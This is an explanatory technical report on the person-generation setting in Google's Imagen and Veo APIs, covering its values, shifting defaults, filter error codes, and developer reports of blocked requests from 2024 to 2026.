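# Person-generation controls in Google's Imagen and Veo APIs

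## How the person setting works

Imagen and Veo are families of generative AI models from Google. Imagen turned a written prompt into still images, and Veo turns a prompt, with or without a picture, into a short video. Developers use such models through an API (application programming interface). A program sends Google a request containing the prompt and settings, and Google's servers return the output or an error. The `personGeneration` setting controls whether people may appear in the output and, if so, whether they may include children.

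Google has withdrawn Imagen from the Gemini API, one of the two APIs that offered it, according to the current version of Google's *Generate images using Imagen*. *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide from Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, gives 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models on both APIs. Veo 2 and Veo 3 were due to shut down on 30 June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that republishes Google's release notes. Veo 3.1 remains available, but Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* now recommends a newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, for most video work and Veo for particular jobs such as extending a scene. Imagen is still the best place to learn how the person setting works because Google documented its checks in more detail than Veo's, and Veo 3.1 takes the same parameter and returns many of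 the same error codes.

### Two APIs with different rules

The Gemini API is the simpler of the two. A developer attaches a key, which identifies the account, to each request. Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for businesses. Google renamed it Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, but much of the documentation still uses the old name. For each Vertex AI request, the developer specifies a Google Cloud project and a region, and uses a temporary access token instead of a key.

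The Gemini API and Vertex AI offered the same Imagen models under different rules. Shortly before the shutdown, Google's *Generate images using Imagen* listed four settings for the Gemini API: the number of images, their size, their aspect ratio and `personGeneration`. Vertex AI had more settings, including a separate threshold for harmful content and two switches that control how much the developer learns about blocked images. The two APIs also had different documented defaults for Imagen 4. For Veo, the values the Gemini API accepts depend on whether the developer supplies a picture. Whether Imagen allows children by default therefore depends on the API, the model and the date.

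### The three values and the default

The value `dont_allow` forbids people and faces, `allow_adult` permits adults but not minors, and `allow_all` permits people of every age. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* gives these definitions for Vertex AI. The Gemini API's definitions are nearly the same, but they mention only people under `dont_allow` and omit the phrase "including celebrities", which Google Cloud adds to `allow_adult`. A separate filter can still block images of celebrities when `allow_adult` is set.

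Neither page gives an age at which a minor becomes an adult. A generated person has no date of birth, so in practice Google's classifier sets the cutoff, based on how young the person looks or how the prompt describes them.

The same three choices have different names in different places. The Vertex AI web console lists them as "Don't allow", "Allow (Adults only)" and "Allow (All ages)". Google Cloud's *Turn the prompt rewriter off*, a 2025 page on Veo, uses `disallow` where other pages use `dont_allow`, and the Gemini image models that replaced Imagen use `ALLOW_NONE`. A developer who copies a value from one page into a request for another model may get an error because the API rejects it.

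When a request omits the parameter, the API applies a default, which has varied with the model, the API and the date. Requests probably omit it often. Google's sample Imagen request for the Gemini API, which asks for a robot holding a red skateboard, sets only the number of images, so anyone who changed only the prompt to ask for people got the default in force at the time.

### One Imagen request, from prompt to picture

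A request to Vertex AI consists of a web address, which names the model, and a body in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. This one follows Google Cloud's template, with an invented prompt:

```json
{
  "instances": [
    { "prompt": "a family eating breakfast in a small kitchen" }
  ],
  "parameters": {
    "sampleCount": 4,
    "personGeneration": "allow_adult",
    "safetySetting": "block_medium_and_above",
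    "includeRaiReason": true
  }
}
```

The prompt goes under `instances` and everything else under `parameters`. The `sampleCount` of four is the default and, for all but one old Imagen version, the maximum. `safetySetting` is the threshold for harmful content. "RAI" stands for "responsible AI", Google's label for its content rules. Most readers would picture children at that breakfast table, but `allow_adult` forbids them, so the request can fail at more than one point.

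The first check on a request happens before the model draws anything. Safety filters (classifiers that look for content Google forbids) assess the prompt and any image the developer uploaded for editing. If either fails, the server rejects the request with error 400, the standard web code for a bad request, and a message that cites "sensitive words" without listing them and suggests rephrasing. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* includes two samples of this error for different model versions. One has a support code, 42876398, deep in the debugging details, and the other has none. Google Cloud lists that code under "Other", so a developer who finds it learns very little.

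A prompt that passes goes to the model, which generates the images. Google's descriptions suggest that `personGeneration` filters the images afterwards, though Google doesn't make clear whether it also affects generation, for instance by steering the model away from drawing children. Google Cloud lists the parameter among those that affect filtering or the reporting of it. Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel*, which defines the setting for programmers who use Google's app toolkit, calls it a filter and says that the adults-only level has images of children "filtered out". If so, the model may well draw the children at breakfast, and Google then discards the picture.

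The filters next assess each finished image separately, so some images in a batch can be returned even if others are blocked. In an example from Google Cloud, a developer asks for four images and the filters remove two. With `includeRaiReason` set to `false`, the response is a list of two images, with no error message or empty slots. A program can detect the missing images only by counting the ones returned.

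When `includeRaiReason` is `true`, the response format depends on the model version. Some versions return the two images and a third entry, a message that two other images were removed because of the current safety filter threshold and that Google won't charge for them. Other versions return four entries, two of them images and two of them the number 56562880, which is the code for violence in an output image. The numbers are harder to read but more useful, because the message doesn't give a category. A developer whose breakfast scene came back two images short couldn't tell from the message whether the children or something else had triggered the filters.

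Google Cloud's documentation gives conflicting defaults for `includeRaiReason`. The default is `false` according to the usage guidelines, which means blocked images are left out without explanation, but `true` according to the instructions for configuring the filters. Anyone who needs the reasons can avoid the ambiguity by setting the parameter to `true`.

Another switch, `includeSafetyAttributes`, returns scores for the prompt and for each unblocked image in up to twelve categories, including violence, weapons, drugs, politics and religion. None of the categories covers age or the presence of a person, and blocked images come back without scores, so a developer can't use them to see how the person setting was applied, such as how close a 25-year-old came to being classified as a child. Google Cloud adds that scores and filters don't correspond one to one (it scores "Health" but never blocks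 on it) and that it withholds the scores of some sensitive filters.

Veo follows much the same order, but more slowly. According to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, the request starts a job on Google's servers, which can take from 11 seconds to six minutes, and the developer's program checks at intervals whether the job is done. Google applies safety filters to the prompt, uploaded photos and the finished video, and the soundtrack can also cause a block. Veo 3.1 makes only one video per request through this API, so if the output fails, the developer gets nothing.

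### The person setting and the safety threshold

The `safetySetting` parameter on Vertex AI is easy to confuse with `personGeneration`, since Google presents both as safety settings and both can stop images from being returned. `safetySetting` controls how strictly Google filters potentially harmful content, such as sexual, violent or hateful material. A classifier gives an image a confidence score for a category like violence, and Google blocks the image if the score exceeds a cut-off set by the parameter. `block_low_and_above` blocks even images with low scores, so it removes the most. The default, `block_medium_and_above`, is more lenient, and `block_only_high` is the most lenient. Google Cloud formerly called these levels `block_most`, `block_some` and `block_few`. It gives no numerical values for them, and it tells customers who want to be able to modify a threshold to contact their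 account team.

The person setting and the safety filter are separate controls. A picture of a toddler with a beach ball should score close to zero for violence, sex and hate, so it should pass the safety filter at the strictest threshold. Google must still remove it under `allow_adult` because the toddler is a minor. A picture of a gory battle between grown men complies with `allow_adult` but may fail the safety filter for violence. Switching to `allow_all` would not help, because it would only allow children in the picture as well. Firebase defines the person filter as one type and, in its definition file for web developers, the safety filter as another type with its own list of levels.

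Developers have run into this separation unexpectedly. In a thread on a Google developer forum, one user of Imagen 3 had set the most lenient threshold, `block_only_high`, along with `allow_adult`. A prompt for a dog walking in a sunny park worked, but a prompt for an adult man in a jogging suit walking a dog in a sunny park failed despite the lenient threshold. The user received a message that permission to generate people was "currently an allowlist-only feature", so Google had to approve the project first. This is one pair of prompts from one account, but it comes close to a controlled comparison, and the error message identifies the person setting as the cause.

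mkcoder, the developer who started that thread, reported a related failure in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*. The prompt asked for a close-up of the determined face of a "John Smith" in a sharp suit, again with `block_only_high`, and the request returned error code 29310472, which belongs to the Celebrity filter. The case is weaker evidence about `personGeneration` because mkcoder spelled the parameter `person_generation`, unlike Google Cloud's template, so the setting may never have taken effect. Still, a filter on people blocked the request at the most lenient threshold. One reply suggested lowering the safety setting, which was already at the lowest of the three documented levels.

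A third report, *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, describes a developer who wanted to animate a picture of a grandfather and grandson on a forest path for a family advertisement. The request used the most permissive person setting, `allow_all`, and the most permissive threshold, `block_only_high`, but Veo refused the picture with a Child code. Part of the account is hard to follow, because the developer says a text-only prompt was blocked and then, a few lines later, says text-to-video without a picture succeeded. The refusal of the picture is clearer, and it fits Google's stated rule that a project needs approval as well as `allow_all` before it may depict minors.

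### Support codes that concern people

When a filter blocks something, the error often includes a support code, an eight-digit number for the filter's category. Google Cloud's usage guidelines for Imagen list over twenty of these codes, and six concern who is in the picture. The third column shows which check Google Cloud assigns each code to.

| Category | Code | Check | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
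| Child | 58061214 | Prompt | The text calls for a child where the request settings or the lack of approval forbid it |
| Child | 17301594 | Output image (in Veo, developers also report it for uploaded images) | The image shows a child under the same conditions |
| Celebrity | 29310472 | Prompt | The text calls for a photorealistic celebrity |
| Celebrity | 15236754 | Output image | The image shows a photorealistic celebrity |
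| People/Face | 39322892 | Output image | The image shows a person or face where the request settings forbid it |
| Celebrity or child | 64151117 | Prompt and output image | A photorealistic celebrity or child breaks Google's safety policies |

According to the 27 August 2025 version of Google Cloud's page on Veo's filters, Google rejects a request for content depicting children if `personGeneration` isn't `allow_all` or if the project isn't on the allowlist. Both cases produce the same Child code, so a developer who gets it after choosing `allow_adult` can't be sure that changing to `allow_all` will fix the problem. The error text sometimes helps. When LetsPlay posted a Veo refusal with code 58061214 in *Need assistance*, the error text included advice to either rephrase the prompt or ask a Google representative for allowlisting.

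The published support codes evidently don't cover every check that Google has run on people. People/Face has a code for output images but none for prompts, which suggests that Google enforces `dont_allow` only after the model has generated the image. But in the jogger's case, Google refused the request at the prompt because it mentioned a man, and the refusal came with no support code.

The description of 17301594 as a code for output images is also too narrow for Veo, which returns it for input images too. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a developer received the code for an image supplied as the starting point of a video, with a message that gave the "person/face generation" settings as the cause. Others in the thread had the same problem, one of them even after allowing all ages. The operators of a children's platform in Turkey quote the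 same message and code in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*. Similarly, the sample error on Google Cloud's current page about Veo's filters is about the input image and includes 15236754, the Celebrity code for images. Most likely, the second code in each pair belongs to an image classifier that Google runs on uploads as well as output.

The same code can mean different things for different models. For Imagen, 64151117 means a celebrity or a child, while for Veo, Google Cloud lists it as a general video safety violation, which may have nothing to do with people. The codes are also based on a classifier's output, which may be wrong. In *Veo 3.1 blocking images of our own AI avatar generated using Nano Banana Pro* (a Gemini image model), kimo_sabe reported getting both the Child and the Celebrity codes for pictures of an invented character who, by the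 developer's account, plainly looked adult and wasn't famous.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Documentation shows what rule Google stated on a given date. An interface definition, such as Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, shows which values a program may send, but not what a model does with them. Developer reports can show where practice differs from the rule. In July 2026, for example, *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* reported that the API was rejecting `allow_adult`, the only value Google documents for Veo 3.1 in some regions. Such a report proves at most that something happened to one account, and people whose requests succeed rarely post about it, so complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate. Measuring that rate requires running a filter on many images of people whose ages are known and counting the mistakes, and the result then applies to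 that filter and that kind of image.

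## How Imagen's defaults changed, 2024 to 2026

Before `personGeneration`, Imagen had an on/off setting, `disablePersonFace`, which developers turned on to keep people and faces out of images. It had no option for age, so a developer couldn't allow adults but exclude children in the request, and any such rule had to come from Google.

Google Cloud introduced a more flexible control on 9 April 2024, with a new version of Imagen 2. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* (2026) cover March 2024 to May 2026 and don't mention `disablePersonFace`, so they can't show when Google stopped supporting it. The Vertex AI dates in the table below come from these notes. The Gemini API dates come from Google's *Gemini deprecations*, a list of models with their release and shutdown dates, and from the API's change log (Google, 2026). Two rows describe saved copies of Google Cloud's page on Imagen's safety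 settings, because Google stated the default there and not in the release notes.

| Date | Event | Person setting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2024 | Google releases `imagegeneration@006`, a version of Imagen 2, on Vertex AI | Google lists a new "person/face setting" without its values or default |
| 31 July 2024 | Imagen 3 opens to approved Vertex AI customers | Google lists the setting again, still without a default |
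| 10 December 2024 | Imagen 3 opens to all Vertex AI customers | No mention |
| 6 February 2025 | Imagen 3 reaches the Gemini API | No mention |
| 20 May 2025 | Imagen 4 enters preview on Vertex AI | No mention |
| 24 June 2025 | Imagen 4 reaches the Gemini API; Google deprecates Imagen 1 and 2 on Vertex AI | No mention |
| 14 August 2025 | Imagen 4 goes on general release on Vertex AI | No mention |
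| 2 September 2025 | Google Cloud updates its settings page | Default is `allow_adult`; no setting permits celebrities |
| 17 February 2026 | Date of a later saved copy of the same page | Default is `allow_all` for Imagen 4; `allow_adult` includes celebrities |
| 24 March 2026 | Google deprecates the remaining Imagen models on Vertex AI | No mention |
| 30 June 2026 | Deadline for Vertex AI customers to migrate | No mention |
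| 17 August 2026 | Final scheduled shutdown date for Imagen on both APIs | The setting goes with the models |

### What Google announced

The April 2024 announcement listed what `imagegeneration@006` added: more aspect ratios, an invisible SynthID watermark, a way to check for it, and safety features that customers could configure. The person setting appeared only in brackets after the last item. Google repeated the list almost word for word for Imagen 3 in July. These entries show when customers got the setting, but not what its default was.

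According to the December 2024 entry, Google opened two Imagen 3 models, a standard one and a faster one, to all customers "without requiring prior approval". That approval was for using the models at all, and Google still required it for the older Imagen versions and for `imagen-3.0-capability`, which edits pictures and makes new ones from reference images. Permission to depict people was separate, and for a time Google refused to generate pictures of even adults unless it had approved the project, as Rival117 found. The entry therefore doesn't show that every customer could make pictures of people from that day.

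Google announced other defaults in the release notes. On the day it introduced the person setting, it warned that the new watermark was on by default and interfered with seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random starting point so that the same prompt produces the same picture, and developers who relied on one had to turn the watermark off. In January 2025 Google announced that the latest Imagen 3 model would rewrite customers' prompts by default, adding detail to improve the pictures. A change that allowed children in generated images by default seems to deserve at least as much notice, but the release notes contain no entry for one.

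### Two versions of one page

A third-party mirror preserves the version of the settings page that Google marked as last updated on 2 September 2025. For API requests, the page listed only two values, `dont_allow` and `allow_adult`, with `allow_adult` as the default and no exceptions for any model. The page's instructions for the web console also listed "Allow (All ages)", but a developer who read only the API instructions wouldn't have learned of that option.

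By 17 February 2026, the date of the later copy, Google Cloud had added `allow_all` to the API instructions. It was now the default for the Imagen 4 generation models, an Imagen 3 editing model and a preview model called product recontext, which puts a product from an image into a new scene. The default was still `allow_adult` for all other models. A copy from May 2026 lists the same defaults.

Google documented a new default for newer models and left the default for the Imagen 3 generation models unchanged. The difference matters most for developers who upgraded. If a developer sent the request for a family at breakfast to Imagen 3 on Vertex AI without a person setting, Google should have returned only adults under the documented default. If the developer then changed only the model name, from Imagen 3 to Imagen 4, the documented default allowed children. Setting `allow_adult` in the request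 would have kept the adults-only rule.

The older rule also remains in third-party documentation. *Enum Class VertexAiImageModel.PersonGeneration* describes the setting in LangChain4j, a library that connects Java programs to AI models. It lists adults only as the default and states that a project must be on Google's allowlist to generate images of children. That matches the September 2025 default. A programmer who read this documentation in 2026 and left the setting out of an Imagen 4 request would have expected adults only, while Google's own page listed all ages as the default.

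### When the change took effect

The two copies show that Google changed its wording between 2 September 2025 and 17 February 2026. The release notes don't narrow that range, because none of the Imagen entries Google Cloud published in that period concerned the person setting. Most were about virtual try-on, a model that shows a person wearing a chosen garment. Google also announced the removal of Imagen 4's preview models and of a fine-tuning feature.

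The change in wording does not establish when, or whether, Imagen 4's behavior changed. Google may have released Imagen 4 with adults only as the default and switched it to all ages some time after 2 September. Or Imagen 4 may have allowed all ages by default from the start, in which case the September page was out of date.

Google did not keep the whole page up to date. In September, the sample request still used `imagegeneration@006`, which Google planned to remove three weeks later. It still used that model in February and May 2026, so Google could also have taken months to document a new default. However, the September version linked to a practice notebook for Imagen 4, which means someone at Google had updated at least part of the page for the new model by then and had left the listed default unchanged.

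An outdated page seems somewhat more likely. Switching the default on a model already on general release would have changed the pictures existing customers received, and Google usually announces changes like that. If the default arrived with a new model, Google would have needed only to update the documentation, and it could easily have been late doing so. This is a judgement about how Google tends to work, and no record of actual requests supports it.

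Logs of Imagen 4 requests from the summer or autumn of 2025 could still show which default was in force, if the requests asked for a child and left out the person-generation parameter. If Google returned an image of a child, the default was probably `allow_all`. A refusal would be weaker evidence, because the project might have lacked approval. Nobody can run new tests on the Gemini API, because Google has withdrawn the models there.

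### From no celebrities to "including celebrities"

In September 2025, Google Cloud defined `allow_adult` as permitting adults except celebrities, and added that "Celebrity generation is not allowed for any setting." By February 2026, it had changed the definition to "adults only, including celebrities".

The new definition of `allow_adult` applied to every model on the page, while the new default applied only to Imagen 4 and a few other models. Setting the parameter explicitly avoided the new default, but the documented meaning of `allow_adult` still changed, even for a developer who had been sending it to Imagen 3 all along.

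The later definition probably means that the person setting stopped excluding celebrities and that the separate celebrity filter determined whether to block them. It doesn't guarantee that Imagen would draw any celebrity on request. A developer whose picture of a famous actor failed could conclude from the September wording that no setting would help, but couldn't tell from the later wording whether the picture should have passed.

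Google published no release note about this change either. It may have relaxed the rule, or only corrected a description that no longer matched the filters.

### Conflicting defaults for the editing model

The 2026 versions of the page give conflicting defaults for the Imagen 3 editing model. The console instructions list `imagen-3.0-capability-002` among the models that allow all ages by default, while the API instructions list `imagen-3.0-capability-001` instead. Both assign `allow_adult` to all other models, so, read literally, the page gives each version of the editing model one default in the console and the opposite default in the API. The mismatch was there in February 2026, and Google Cloud hadn't corrected it by May.

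The obvious explanation is a typing error, but both versions existed, since Google Cloud gave them separate entries when it deprecated the Imagen models in March 2026. Perhaps both allowed all ages by default and each list left one out, or perhaps Google updated one list for a new version and forgot the other. It's also possible, though less likely, that the console and the API applied different defaults.

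The ambiguity mattered in practice because this model edits pictures that customers supply. If a parent uploaded a family photograph to replace its background, Google might refuse the edited picture under `allow_adult` because it showed a child. That could be why Google gave the editing model the broader default while the Imagen 3 text-to-image models kept the narrower one, though Google hasn't explained the choice. A developer could avoid the contradiction by setting the parameter in every request.

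### The Gemini API kept adults only

Shortly before the shutdown, the Gemini API's Imagen page still listed `allow_adult` as the default, so the two APIs' documentation had opposite rules on generating images of children with the same Imagen 4 models.

| | Vertex AI, September 2025 | Vertex AI, February 2026 | Gemini API, shortly before the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for Imagen 4 | `allow_adult` (no exceptions by model) | `allow_all` | `allow_adult` |
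| Values listed for API requests | `dont_allow`, `allow_adult` | All three | All three, with `allow_all` unavailable in some regions |
| Celebrities | Forbidden under every setting | Included in `allow_adult` | Not mentioned |

Developers who used Firebase could easily overlook the difference, since Firebase's toolkit works with both APIs. *Imagen से Gemini Nano Banana मॉडल पर माइग्रेट करना*, the Hindi edition of Firebase's migration guide, includes sample Imagen code that selects the API in a single line and requests an astronaut riding a horse, with no person setting. Both defaults allow an adult astronaut, but if the prompt had described a school sports day, switching the API could have changed whether the picture could include children.

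Google says it shut down Imagen 3 on the Gemini API on 10 November 2025 and recommended Imagen 4 in its place, but Vertex AI customers could keep using Imagen 3 into 2026. For several months, Vertex AI therefore had two documented defaults in use, depending on the model, while the Gemini API had only Imagen 4.

### How Google retired Imagen

Google uses "deprecation" to mean announcing that it will stop supporting a model and "shutdown" to mean turning the model off. On Vertex AI, it started with the oldest models, deprecating Imagen 1 and 2 on 24 June 2025 and scheduling their removal for 24 September. It told customers to move to Imagen 3.

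Imagen 4 was still new at the time, and little in the following months suggested that it would be the last Imagen version. On 17 February 2026, Google Cloud was still recommending `imagen-4.0-generate-001`, the standard Imagen 4 model, to customers who were using preview versions. On 24 March, it deprecated that model too. The March notice covered fourteen endpoints (the addresses at which programs reach particular models), including every Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 generation model on general release. Google recommended `gemini-2.5-flash-image` as the replacement for all of them and advised customers to switch before 30 June 2026 "to avoid service disruption".

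Some customers heard a day earlier. The developer who posted *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026) on a Google forum received an email on 23 March, when Google's public list of retirement dates still had no date for the model. The developer's app let users edit part of a picture by painting a mask over it. The recommended Gemini model didn't appear to accept masks, and Imagen 4 had no editing version. Losing the person setting mattered much less for this app than losing mask editing, its main function.

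On 1 June 2026 Google listed 2 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for the replacement model, `gemini-2.5-flash-image`, on the Gemini API. That was about three months after the Vertex AI migration deadline. Google later extended the model's availability on its business platform to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

Imagen's shutdown date moved at least twice. In an early version of its English migration guide, Firebase announced that all Imagen models would shut down on 24 June 2026, and Google had the same date in its Gemini API list on 1 June. A version of the Japanese edition, *Imagen から Gemini 画像モデル(「Nano Banana」)に移行する*, gives 30 June as the earliest date, which matches the Vertex AI deadline. On 15 June, Google announced that it would shut down the Gemini API's three Imagen 4 models on 17 August. Firebase adopted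 17 August as the earliest date for both APIs.

The exact day Google removed the models from the Gemini API is hard to confirm. The API's change log has no entry for the removal between 17 August and 13 October 2026, although Google logged the shutdown of its Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June.

For Vertex AI, the evidence is weaker still. Google Cloud published no notice of Imagen's closure up to 18 September, even though it had reported the retirement of two preview versions of its Gemini image models on 17 July. The best evidence is Firebase's Hindi guide, which drops the phrase "as early as" and gives 17 August as the shutdown date for both APIs. The guide recommends a model that Google released on 6 October, so Firebase must have revised it on or after that day, but it still describes the shutdown in the future tense. So 17 August 2026 is the best available date for the end of Imagen on Vertex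 AI, but it comes from a schedule rather than a report that Google had turned the models off.

Developers who moved to the Gemini image models through Firebase could not keep their `personGeneration` setting. Firebase marks it as unsupported in the guide's table of replacements and notes that the new models can generate people by default.

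## What each Veo version accepts

For Veo 3 and Veo 3.1, the Gemini API permits only one `personGeneration` value for each kind of request, depending on whether the developer supplies a picture. Setting the parameter in every request therefore helps less than it did with Imagen, where it could avoid most of the trouble over defaults.

### The permitted values in June 2026

Google's *Gemini API の Veo 3.1 で動画を生成する*, the Japanese edition of the Gemini API's Veo guide, listed the values below on 30 June 2026. They apply outside the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, where Google has separate rules.

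| Model | Text prompt alone | Starting image supplied | Other kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | `allow_all`, `allow_adult`, `dont_allow` | `allow_adult`, `dont_allow` | No separate rule |
| Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast | `allow_all` only | `allow_adult` only | No separate rule |
| Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast | `allow_all` only | `allow_adult` only | Extension: `allow_all` only. Interpolation and reference images: `allow_adult` only |
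| Veo 3.1 Lite | `allow_all` only | `allow_adult` only | Interpolation and reference images: `allow_adult` only |

Extension continues a video that Veo made earlier, adding seven seconds at a time, up to 20 times. For interpolation, the developer supplies the first and last frames and Veo fills in what happens between them. The developer can also supply up to three reference images of one person, character or product, and Veo keeps the subject's appearance in a new scene. Lite, the cheapest version of Veo 3.1, can't extend videos, and the guide is unclear on whether it takes reference images.

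Google enforces at least part of this table. The rejected `allow_adult` requests in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* were text prompts, and the developer assumed the project needed approval. A reply explained that it didn't, because `allow_adult` works only when the request includes an image, and suggested sending `allow_all` or leaving the parameter out for text requests. The guide gives no default for Veo 3.1, but if a request works without the parameter, the default is presumably the one value Google permits. The developer was in Sweden, where the documented regional rule is different, so the case is better evidence of how the API behaves than of what Google intended.

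### A family at a table, by text and by photograph

Suppose a developer outside the restricted regions wants a video of a family eating breakfast. They could describe the scene in text or supply a photograph for Veo to animate. The table shows which value to send for each version of the scene.

| What the developer wants | Veo 2 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From text: parents and children | `allow_all` | `allow_all` |
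| From text: a family of adults, no children | `allow_adult` | No value guarantees this |
| From text: the laid table, nobody there | `dont_allow` | No value guarantees this |
| From a photograph of the parents alone | `allow_adult` | `allow_adult` |
| From a photograph of the parents and a six-year-old | No permitted value | No permitted value |
| From a photograph of the empty kitchen, with nobody walking in | `dont_allow` | No value guarantees this |

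Both models may show children when the request is only text (the first row). Google's guide includes a sample video of a girl holding a golden retriever puppy in a park, made from a one-line prompt. Google's filters can still block the family video for other reasons.

Google should refuse the photograph with the six-year-old under both Veo 2 and Veo 3.1. Veo 2 lets the developer choose between `allow_adult`, which forbids the child, and `dont_allow`, which forbids the whole family. Veo 3.1 offers only `allow_adult`. Both models accept a text prompt describing the same three people at the same table, though. Cropping the child out of the photograph would make it acceptable under `allow_adult`.

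As the other rows show, Veo 2 let developers ask Google to keep children, or all people, out of a video made from text. Veo 3.1 no longer offers this option, so developers have to do this themselves.

### Keeping people out when the setting can't

`allow_all` permits people but doesn't tell Veo to add them. In July 2025, the sample code in Google's *Generate video using Veo*, an earlier edition of the guide, sent `allow_all` with a prompt for a purring kitten asleep in the sunshine. Such a prompt will rarely produce a person. It is harder for a developer to keep unwanted people out of scenes where they are likely to appear, such as an empty playground at noon or a market street.

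The July guide also described a `negativePrompt` parameter, a list of things to "discourage the model from generating". Google advised developers to name the unwanted things and avoid words such as "no" and "don't", so "wall, frame" was better than "no walls". A developer who wanted an empty street would presumably have written "people, faces, crowd". This parameter is weaker than `dont_allow` because it influences what Veo draws but doesn't block a video in which a person appears anyway. Google's *在 Gemini API 中使用 Veo 3 生成视频*, a Chinese edition of the guide from 15 September 2025, still listed `negativePrompt`, but the June 2026 table of Gemini API parameters doesn't.

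Google rewrites Veo prompts before they reach the model, as it did for Imagen 3. In July 2025, Gemini API customers could turn the rewriter off for Veo 2 but not for Veo 3. Google doesn't describe the rewriter as adding people, but a developer who can't turn it off can't rule out that it will add customers to "a café terrace in the morning".

The remaining option is to check the finished video. Veo 3.1 produces 24 frames a second, and a passer-by might be visible in only a few frames, so a program that checks one frame per second could miss that person. If the check finds a person, the developer has to request another video, and Google presumably charges for both, since the first one passed its filters.

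In principle, a developer can restore the adults-only rule for an invented scene by first generating a still image of adults at a table, then giving it to Veo as the starting frame. This puts the request under `allow_adult`. Google's 2025 guides demonstrated the same two steps with a calico kitten, using Imagen for the still. The method requires an extra request and fixes the opening shot.

Extending a clip follows the text rule, so a video that began under `allow_adult` continues under `allow_all`. Veo works from the last second of the earlier clip and, if the developer supplies one, a new prompt. The published values permit a prompt in which the couple's children run in from the garden, even though Google would have refused a starting photograph of the same children. A developer who needs only adults throughout the video should check each extension separately.

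### Why a photograph may get a stricter rule

Google's guide doesn't give a reason for the rule, but the most likely one is that a photograph can show a real child. A video made from it would show that child moving, and perhaps speaking, in ways that never happened, and the uploader might have no right to use the picture. When Veo works from text alone, it invents the child's face.

The image rule applies roughly where a user could supply a picture of a real child. Starting frames, interpolation and reference images all accept outside pictures, and all get the image rule. Extension fits this pattern. It gets the text rule, and the Gemini API extends only videos that Veo generated, so users can't upload a home movie of a child and add seven seconds to it.

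The adults-only rule also covers pictures of children who aren't real. Google suggests using frames from earlier Veo videos for interpolation, and a frame that shows a child falls under the rule even if Veo generated the child from a text prompt. Google may have decided that it can't reliably tell generated faces from real ones in uploaded pictures, and so applied one rule to all of them as a precaution.

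A less clear example is *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*, in which a Turkish children's platform asked for approval. Its pictures were AI-generated cartoon illustrations for storybooks, but they were probably based on photographs of real children, since the platform also mentions parental consent and deleting the original photos within seven days. The request is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that Google isn't thinking of real children.

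Veo's age restrictions seem to depend on a person's age in the picture, not their current age. In *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a documentary company asked for permission to animate childhood photographs of women who are now mothers and grandmothers. The women can consent for themselves, but a classifier detects only a child in the photographs.

Concern about real children explains why Google restricts photographs, but not why it removed `allow_adult` and `dont_allow` from text requests, where a stricter setting would only have reduced the number of children shown. Technical difficulty isn't a convincing reason either, since Google Cloud offers an adults-only setting for text requests to the same Veo 3.1 model family.

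### How the Gemini API's rules developed

By 18 July 2025, Google had already narrowed the choice for text requests. Veo 3 was then in preview and did not accept images, and the guide described `allow_all` as "currently the only available" value for it. A comment in the sample code limited the other two values to Veo 2, which Google still recommended for dependable production use. The word "currently" suggests that Google might have been planning to add more values, but none had appeared for text requests by June 2026.

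By 15 September 2025, Veo 3 had left preview and could animate a supplied picture, a feature added at some point in the previous two months. In the first documented rule for image input, Google permitted only `allow_adult` (adults only), while it still permitted only `allow_all` for text input. No copy of the guide shows that Veo 3 customers could once animate pictures of children and later lost that ability.

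Veo 3.1 kept the same division and applied it to the newer kinds of request. Google launched Veo 3.1 Lite on 31 March 2026 and described it as its most cost-efficient video model. The June guide gives Lite the same single values as the larger versions, so it offers customers no additional choice over person generation.

All three copies of the guide list the same permitted values for Veo 2. Veo 2 never accepted `allow_all` with a starting image, so the stricter rule for starting images predates Veo 3. The main change after Veo 2 was that Google stopped letting Gemini API customers choose a narrower setting than the one it had picked.

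### Veo on Vertex AI

On Vertex AI, Google Cloud kept the choice between allowing only adults and allowing no people. On 21 May 2025, Google Cloud's *Veo* page listed "Allow (Adults only)" as the web console's default and "Don't allow" as the alternative. Both options applied to text prompts and supplied images, and the page covered Veo 2 and the Veo 3 preview. API requests used the values `allow_adult` and `disallow`, the latter being Google Cloud's spelling of `dont_allow` for Veo.

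On 18 July 2025, Google Cloud's *Generate videos using text prompts* listed the same default. The Gemini API guide of that date permitted only `allow_all` for Veo 3, so the two APIs had opposite documented rules for a text prompt about a family sent to the Veo 3 preview.

The instructions for Veo 3.1 have barely changed since 2025. As of 19 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Generate videos from text prompts* lists `allow_adult` as the default and `disallow` as the only other value. In October 2026, Google Cloud's *Generate videos from references* listed the same two values for requests with reference images.

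| Veo 3.1 | Gemini API, June 2026 | Vertex AI, June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Values for text prompts | `allow_all` only | `allow_adult` (default) or `disallow` |
| Values with reference images | `allow_adult` only | `allow_adult` (default) or `disallow` |
| Children | Permitted from text, forbidden with a supplied image | Require `allow_all` and Google's approval |
| Videos per request | 1 | 1 to 4 |

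Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, the page on Veo's filters, states the approval condition, which was the same in June 2026 as in August 2025. Vertex AI therefore has a third value, `allow_all`, that the instructions for making videos leave out. A customer who reads only those instructions would conclude that Veo 3.1 can't show children on Vertex AI, but an approved project can request them.

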